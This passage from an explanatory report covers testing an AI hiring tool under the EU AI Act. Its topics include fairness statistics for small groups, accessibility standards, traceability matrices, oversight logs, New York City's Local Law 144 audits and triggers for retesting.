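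Combining characteristics shrinks groups further. If 27 of the 60 are women, four of those women trained abroad and two of the four are invited, the interval for their invitation rate runs from 15 to 85 per cent. The same happens in real data. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 people.

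Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide the worst treatment. For example, a tool might invite 70 per cent of older men and younger women, but only 30 per cent of older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 50 per cent for each sex and each age group, so testing one characteristic at a time would show no disparity.

Pooling several months of data is the easiest remedy. If the tool keeps inviting 40 per cent of the over-55s, three months give 72 invitations among 180 applicants and an interval from 33 to 47 per cent, just low enough to show that the ratio is below four-fifths. But the total would also be 72 if monthly invitations fell from 30 to 24 to 18, so pooling can hide the fact that a tool is getting steadily worse. It also mixes old and new versions of the tool. Testers should count people, not applications,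 because one person applying three times adds less information than three people do. The speech recognition test had 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. Herlihy and colleagues found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones when they treated every recording as independent, but not when they counted by speaker.

With targeted sampling, the team looks for more people from the small group. Results for 400 applicants over 55 would narrow the interval to between 35 and 45 per cent. Finding them is difficult because volunteers or another employer's applicants may differ from the people who apply to this one. The team must also weight the group to its real share of applicants before it quotes an overall figure. Members of small groups may also tire of requests for their data.

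Statistical models can share information between groups. A simple version, called empirical Bayes, pulls each group's rate towards the average:

estimate = average + w × (group's rate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and σ² is the variance due to chance in the group's own rate, which is larger for smaller groups. If the average rate is 50 per cent, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and σ² for the over-55s is 0.25/60, then w is 0.375 and their estimated rate rises from 40 to 46 per cent.

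Herlihy and colleagues' own method also estimates separate contributions from age, gender and ethnicity, so the estimate for older women draws on data from all women and all older people. On the hospital data, both methods were much more accurate for groups of 25 or fewer than calculating each group's result separately. Herlihy and colleagues' method gave confidence intervals that were up to 20 per cent narrower and still reliable.

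The drawback is that the simple model's estimates are biased towards the average. If the tool rejected all four older women who trained abroad, the model would still estimate their selection rate at 48 per cent. That estimate is sensible if the rejections were due to chance, but badly wrong if the tool can't process foreign certificates. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) similarly warns that a related family of models often relies on strong assumptions that the data may not meet.

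Testing many groups also creates false alarms. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81 per cent. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such analyses, ranks groups by the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence, and displays the highest-ranked ones. The hiring team could use such a ranking to choose which groups to investigate, then confirm any gap on new applications.

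For the smallest groups, the specification should allow a verdict of "not enough data" as well as pass and fail. In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the share of missed cases, but concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the groups fared equally. A person can still read the individual cases. At four minutes each, reading all 36 rejected applications from people over 55 takes less than two and a half hours.

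### An interface that people can use

Accessibility is the part of diversity with the most developed criteria. EN 301 549, the European standard for the accessibility of digital products and services, turns broad needs into individual checks. ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), the draft of the latest version, does this in four steps:

1. It states a need, such as using a product without vision.
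2. It gives the condition under which a requirement applies, in a phrase that starts "Where ICT". A product without sound, for example, needs no alternative to sound.
3. It sets technical criteria. Those for websites, documents and software follow version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the web standards body W3C.
4. It describes a sufficient test for each requirement, so that different testers get similar results.

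Some of the advice gives specific measurements. For example, a note on best practice recommends that the letter "x" in the smallest text be at least 1.2 millimetres high when the reader is 400 millimetres away.

This was possible partly because many barriers are in the product itself, so a tester can check whether a form field has a label that a screen reader can read without knowing who will fill it in. A recruiter's detection rate, by contrast, also depends on the recruiter. The drafters could also build on existing web guidelines. The standard began as a tool for public procurement, so buyers needed something they could put in a contract. EU directives on public-sector websites and on products and services later gave companies a legal reason to follow it. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* describes the result as "a set of practical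 characteristics" rather than a vague objective.

Article 16 of the AI Act refers providers of high-risk systems to the same two directives, so the standard matters for the hiring tool. The new version came out on 2 September 2026, but according to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026), the 2021 version keeps its legal role until the Official Journal cites the new one. The authority expected the citation on 16 December. A team starting work today should build to the new version.

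The criteria are weakest on making products understandable. For people with limited cognition, language or learning, the draft calls for features that make a product "simpler and easier to understand, operate and use", without saying how much simpler. An annex on the subject only points to further resources. The clause doesn't require translation, so an English-only form could meet it even when an applicant reads little English. For people with several access needs, the draft says that the solution depends on the combination of needs.

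The checks also don't show whether someone can finish the whole task. The team could ask 20 screen reader users to submit an application and require 18 to succeed without help. But with 18 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent, so the test is better for finding faults than for proving a success rate. An accessible form doesn't guarantee a fair score. A blind applicant might complete it easily and then lose points because the tool can't interpret a degree from a special school.

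### Turning different people's needs into requirements

Needs that aren't listed in any standard have to come from people. In *AI for All*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2023) tried to make this process systematic. They found 45 challenges in 48 academic papers and 46 guidelines in other publications, then merged them into 23 themes about people, data, process, system and governance. To turn the themes into requirements, they adapted the user story, a short sentence that gives someone's role, what they want and why.

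A user story counts as a diversity requirement only if it mentions a protected characteristic, either in the role ("a non-binary user") or in the system's behaviour, and concerns something the project's owner controls. A start-up, for example, can't write a requirement for national education policy.

Four experts then wrote stories for two invented systems. Their stories about a face recognition system that opens office doors included a woman in a niqab, a firefighter in heavy uniform and a smoker who goes in and out all day. Those about a medical voice assistant included a noisy ward and a doctor with a stammer. The researchers gave the same material to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Its output for the door system mostly covered familiar characteristics such as race, gender, religion and disability. For the voice assistant, its output included patients' cultures and beliefs, while the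 experts had concentrated on how doctors speak. Bano and colleagues recommend using both experts and GPT-4.

The exercise shows that the format can produce specific, varied requirements. No group worked without the format, so the exercise does not show whether it works better than an ordinary discussion. All four experts were researchers in the field, and nobody built a system from the stories. Some of the stories also conflict. For example, one manager wants detailed reports on staff movements, while a transgender employee wants privacy.

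Most of the stories also lack a threshold, such as a maximum error rate for "Recognise my voice accurately". The hiring team could start with "As an applicant over 55, I want the tool to ignore the year I left school, so that my age doesn't count against me". Testers could then submit 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in that year and allow the recommendation to differ in at most five pairs, the limit the team already uses for irrelevant details.

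### Whether consultation changes the design

Critics object that consultation easily becomes a formality. Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, argued in 1969 that consultation is tokenism when people can speak but have no power to make officials act. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, won some changes to the city's welfare model but couldn't stop the pilot.

Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025), in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, offer 253 questions for assessing how inclusive an AI system is, one of which is whether end users are involved. They checked the questions with simulated people instead of real ones, using GPT-4o to invent 70 people in AI jobs and answer for them, and they acknowledge that they ran no standard participatory study. The simulated answers led them to reword seven questions. Simulation is an easy way to find unclear wording, but it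 can't reveal barriers that are missing from the model's training data.

How much formality matters depends on the purpose of participation. If the purpose is to find faults, a company can listen, fix the problems it agrees with and keep all the power. If the purpose is to respect affected people's right to a say in systems that assess them, getting better at finding faults is not enough. Critics mostly have the second purpose in mind, while engineering methods such as user stories serve the first. A team should state which purpose it is committing to.

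A log of each point raised, the team's decision and its reason is a better measure of participation than the number of meetings, which is a poor one. But a single acceptance rate can still overstate how much influence participants had. Suppose 12 volunteers raise 40 points, 30 about wording and layout and ten about the selection criteria. If the company accepts 29 of the 30 and one of the ten, it can report that it acted on 75 per cent, even though it rejected nine of the ten points about the criteria. The log should therefore group points by what they would change, including whether to build the tool at all.

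A fixed target for acceptance would be a mistake, because participants disagree and some proposals are bad. The team could instead require:

- consultation before it fixes the criteria and thresholds
- a written answer to every point within 20 working days
- a check by the participants that each change solves the problem they raised

If participation is meant to give people a say, the team also has to name at least one decision it can't make without their agreement, such as lowering the recruiters' required detection rate.

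## Assembling the evidence and keeping it current

A test result is convincing only if someone who wasn't there can check it. Buscemi and colleagues note that under the AI Act, either the provider of a high-risk system or an independent organisation called a notified body checks that the system complies. Providers of hiring tools check their own, so the first outsider to examine the evidence may be a careful customer, or an authority investigating a complaint two years later, when the engineers who ran the tests have left.

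### Tracing a requirement from the law to a test result

Engineers often keep a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the text it comes from, the design that should meet it and the test that checked it. Here is one row for the hiring tool, with its columns set out vertically:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | AI Act, Article 14(1): people can effectively oversee the tool while it is in use |
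| Risk | The tool rejects an applicant who meets the job's criteria |
| Requirement | Trained recruiters working at their normal pace overturn at least 80% of wrong recommendations |
| Design | Letters wait two working days, the CV appears beside the recommendation, and recruiters have four minutes per application |
| Test | Version 3.2, four recruiters, 2,000 applications with 400 seeded errors |
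| Result | 336 caught (84%, interval 80.1% to 87.3%): pass |
| Limits | No borderline candidates, and errors four times as common as in real work |
| Next test | Employer, next quarter, or sooner if the version, the recruiters or the time per application changes |

An assessor can follow the row in either direction. Starting from the law reveals duties that nobody tested, and starting from a result reveals tests that don't match the product, such as a pass for version 3.1 filed under version 3.2. The matrix also makes it easier to find the results that a change puts in doubt. If the employer cuts the reviewing time from four minutes to two, for example, a search for "four minutes" finds every affected result.

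The assessor should also recount the 336 errors in the raw data and ask how many other tests the company ran. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to include all test reports, dated and signed, so a company that failed four tests and passed the fifth must include all five reports. The company must keep the documentation for ten years.

The software company may not be able to fill in every cell. If its tool uses another firm's language model, the company is still responsible for the whole tool's compliance, as Punzi and colleagues point out, even where only the model's supplier knows the facts. Where the company can't get those facts, it should write "unknown" in the cell and name the test it ran on the finished tool instead.

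Many companies seem to rely on trust where they should have evidence. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the UK. Eleven described too much reliance on good faith and assumptions, ten said they had to trust blindly in other companies' compliance, and eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the counts don't show how common these problems are.

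### What the assessment instruments measure

Four published instruments could help fill in the "test" column. They treat oversight and fairness differently.

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which the EU's expert group published in 2020, is a set of questions that a team answers about its own system. The oversight questions cover topics such as training and a stop button. The fairness questions include whether the team has a metric for its chosen definition of fairness, but the list doesn't calculate that metric.

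AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022. It combines process checks, for which a company supplies documents, with technical tests run on the model. The original toolkit had technical tests for fairness (such as comparing error rates between groups), explainability and robustness, but it covered human agency and oversight only through process checks.

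Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the AI Act into benchmarks for language models and ran them on 12 models. They concluded that the principle of human agency and oversight imposes no technical requirements on a model, because it concerns the whole system and its use in society. They found no clear technical definition of "corrigibility", which in the Act refers to how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, so they left it without a benchmark. They did score bias (stereotyped portrayals of groups) and fairness (whether people get equal results when a model helps to decide about them), and almost all the models did badly in this area.

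The fourth instrument is the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, which links the Act's requirements to 66 ways of verifying them.

| Instrument | Agency and oversight | Fairness and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI | Questions | Questions, including whether the team uses a metric |
| AI Verify (2022) | Process checks | Process checks and computed metrics |
| COMPL-AI | No requirements for the model | Benchmark scores |
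| Buscemi and colleagues | Seven process checks | Three process checks and two tests |

Three of the four thus assess oversight through process questions, and the other omits it. For fairness, two compute metrics and the other two call for them. However, COMPL-AI does score two abilities related to oversight and agency under the heading of transparency. One test uses 74 questions to check whether a model denies being human, which bears on people's agency. Another measures calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Guldimann and colleagues connect calibration partly with the Article 14 duty to let overseers interpret outputs correctly, but a well-calibrated model doesn't help a recruiter who misreads the confidence figure.

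Testing time and scope probably explain much of the difference. Software can compute a fairness metric in minutes from a model and labelled data, whereas the test in the matrix takes 133 hours of recruiters' time. Guldimann and colleagues also examined models in isolation, so they had no overseer to test.

None of the four requires a count of the errors that overseers catch. One check in the mapping is whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor could answer that by testing operators with seeded errors, or only by reading a job description. The mapping was applied at the vehicle maker Scania to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. The planned evidence includes the software's detection rate but no equivalent figure for the engineers who review its alerts.

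The fairness figures also don't show whether a system is fair enough. The mapping's fairness test checks whether a team applies metrics across protected groups, but it doesn't specify which metric or threshold to use. A company that uses any of these instruments still needs to set its own pass marks and, for oversight, run its own experiment.

### What a log must hold

Between experiments, logs are the main evidence of how oversight is working. prEN 18229-1, a European draft standard from May 2026, covers logging under the AI Act and relies for some of its requirements on ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft standard on logging. Under the international draft, a log entry can include the time, source, event type, data and severity level. The draft gives "user override" as an example of an event type and human oversight as one of three categories of trigger for making an entry.

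To reconstruct a review, an assessor needs the tool's proposal, what the recruiter saw and the final decision. For one application, the record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Version 3.2 recommends "reject", reason given: "required licence missing" |
| What the recruiter saw | Screen layout 7, recommendation visible from the start, CV page 1 opened, page 2 not opened |
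| Recruiter and times | Recruiter R3, opened at 10:42:05, decided at 10:46:12 |
| Final decision | "Reject" confirmed, reason given: "no licence" |
| Consequence | Letter sent two working days later |

If the licence is on page 2 of the CV, the record shows that the recruiter never opened that page, so the company could make the tool display the relevant page automatically. If the recruiter had opened it, more time or training might be a better remedy. A log with only the proposal and the decision would be the same in both cases. Even the full record can't show whether the recruiter read an open page.

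ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The documentation should explain how the team chose the events and what happens if the log runs out of storage. If that happens with the hiring tool, the safest response is probably to hold all letters until logging works again.

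The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, the employer may still have test reports but no record of how anyone reviewed that application. The employer should base the retention period on how long applicants have to bring a claim, then delete the records, because data protection law doesn't allow it to keep them indefinitely.

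### When logging becomes surveillance of staff

The example record also shows that one recruiter took four minutes and seven seconds and agreed with the tool. A manager could use such records to rank recruiters by speed or by how often they disagree with it. Recruiters who expect this may leave applications open while they do something else, or follow the tool to avoid standing out. The surveillance would then make the logs less reliable evidence of oversight.

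The law limits what an employer can do with these records, which are personal data about the recruiters under the GDPR. In Germany, works councils have a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. An AI system that rated recruiters from their logs could itself be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those for monitoring and evaluating workers.

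ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements and to protect logged information in a way that takes account of its different users' purposes. In the hiring tool, the log could hold a code such as "R3" instead of a name, and managers could see figures only for the whole team. One designated person could link codes to names for reasons the employer has agreed with staff, such as investigating a serious incident.

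One drawback is that an employer could no longer identify a recruiter who approves everything unread, but a test with 100 seeded errors per recruiter is too small to justify action against an individual anyway. The tool can also pass a run of five-second approvals to a colleague for review without showing a manager who made them.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's experience shows what publishing fairness figures achieves on its own. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. It also requires the employer to publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

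The auditor calculates an "impact ratio". For a tool that selects people, this is the selection rate ratio, with the most selected group as the baseline. The audit must compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men. The auditor can leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, or for how many qualified people the tool rejects.

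For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap in who gets selected. Suppose half of group A and half of group B score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10 per cent of applicants, and this includes 15 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33.

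Pooled data can also hide a gap. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if it contributed its own data. For example, ten employers might each have the same number of applicants, split equally between group A and group B. Nine select half of each group, while the tenth selects 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.96 in the pooled data but 0.6 at the tenth employer.

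The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the hiring tool's ratio of 0.67 and keep using it without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. In the City of New York's example of an audit, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the law requires no action in response. That figure is based on 12 women, three of whom scored above the median, so chance could explain much of the gap. The rule doesn't require a confidence interval, which would make this clear.

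The rule applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the law does not cover employers if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. An employer can therefore use human oversight as a reason not to audit for fairness. In the example, recruiters accept about 91 per cent of the hiring tool's recommendations. They may be weighing each CV themselves or following the tool, and the employer decides which description fits and does not have to publish its reasoning.

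The law gives applicants little agency. An employer must give those who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool, and the notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process. But the rule doesn't oblige the employer to provide one.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. A missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or decided that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, but employers with lower ratios also have a reason to stay out of the law's scope, since publishing a low ratio could help an applicant who sues. The published audits therefore can't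 show how fair hiring tools are in general.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the department had found one.

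The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants then often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The fine is at most $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate breach, so using an unaudited tool for 250 days could cost an employer up to $374,000 if the city detected it.

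The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the law was still in effect when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed it in August 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was emphasising enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

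More inspectors will probably catch employers that clearly need an audit and don't have one. But this law doesn't prohibit a low ratio, and inspectors will still have to argue with employers about how much weight recruiters gave to a score. State lawmakers have proposed closing that loophole and letting applicants sue both employers and the companies that make the tools. A duty to audit would be easier to enforce if it applied to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever role the employer says its recruiters play.

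### When to test again

New York's audit expires after a year. A date is easy to enforce, but a company can replace the model the day after the audit. Buscemi and colleagues recommend reassessing a system after model updates, data drift or changes in how people use it. For the hiring tool, the team could agree on these triggers:

| Trigger | How the team notices | What it tests again |
|---|---|---|
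| New version of the tool, or of a model inside it | Notice from the supplier, required by contract | Everything, with seeded errors that suit the new version |
| Different applicants | A group's coverage ratio falls below 0.8, or the employer recruits for a new type of job | Fairness measures and detection rate |
| Different recruiters or less time | Staff records and workload figures | Detection rate and false override rate |
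| Drift in the override rate | The monthly total leaves its expected range | Detection rate and false override rate |
| Drift in selection rates | A group's rate leaves its expected range | Fairness measures for that group |

Some changes that affect an AI system happen outside it. At Scania, the traffic inside a vehicle can change when another component gets new firmware, so the plan is to monitor it and review or retrain the model if it shifts. The hiring tool could face the same problem if the employer redesigned its application form.

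To set an expected range, the team needs to know how much a rate varies by chance. Recruiters with a detection rate of 84 per cent and a false override rate of 5 per cent overturn about 537 of the month's 6,000 recommendations. The standard deviation of this count is √(n × p × (1 − p)), or about 22, where n is the number of recommendations and p is the override rate. A common rule is to investigate any total more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means fewer than 471 or more than 603 overrides. Real totals will vary more than this because vacancies differ from month to month, so the team should adjust the range after collecting several months of data.

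The override rate can stay steady even when recruiters are missing more errors. Suppose a new kind of CV doubles the tool's errors to 600, and recruiters catch only 42 per cent because the errors are unfamiliar. They still catch 252 errors and overturn 270 correct recommendations. The total of 522 overrides is well within the range, but the number of missed errors has risen from 48 to 348. The employer therefore has to keep the quarterly seeded test even when every chart looks normal.

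Alarms also work badly for small groups. If 60 people over the age of 55 apply each month and the tool usually invites 24 of them, the three-standard-deviation range runs from 13 to 35 invitations. Their selection rate could fall from 40 to 22 per cent without setting off the alarm. Pooling several months of data can detect smaller drops but delays the alarm.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

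The software company has the model and the release tests, while the employer has the recruiters, the applicants and the records of real decisions. The AI Act requires the software company, as provider, to monitor its product after the sale, and the employer, as deployer, to monitor its use and report risks. The draft standards follow the same division. The draft quality management standard, EN 18286, has clauses on changes to AI systems and post-market monitoring, and prEN 18229-1 has one on logging events that help the deployer monitor the system.

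The contract should specify what each side sends the other. The employer could supply monthly totals of recommendations, overrides and invitations by group, without names. The company could announce each new version 30 days ahead and let the employer keep the old one until its recruiters have passed a test with the new one. With totals from many employers, the company can also find rare faults sooner. If 50 employers each receive two applications a month with a particular foreign certificate, none will see a pattern, but the company can examine 100 cases a month. It should report each employer's results separately, so that a good average doesn't hide bad results at one employer.

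An employer that alters the tool may have to do more of the work. Retraining the model on its own recruiters' decisions could count as a "substantial modification", which would make the employer the provider under the Act. prEN 18229-1 includes a clause on logging events that may indicate such a change.

The company and the employer may also get different results. Suppose recruiters caught 84 per cent of seeded errors in the company's test but catch only 70 per cent at the employer's office. The company and the employer should first compare the office conditions with those in the traceability matrix. If the employer gave its recruiters 72 seconds per application instead of four minutes, it has to restore the time or stop relying on the company's result. If the recruiters had the full four minutes, the company should find out whether the tool or its own test is at fault before it sells that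 version to anyone else.
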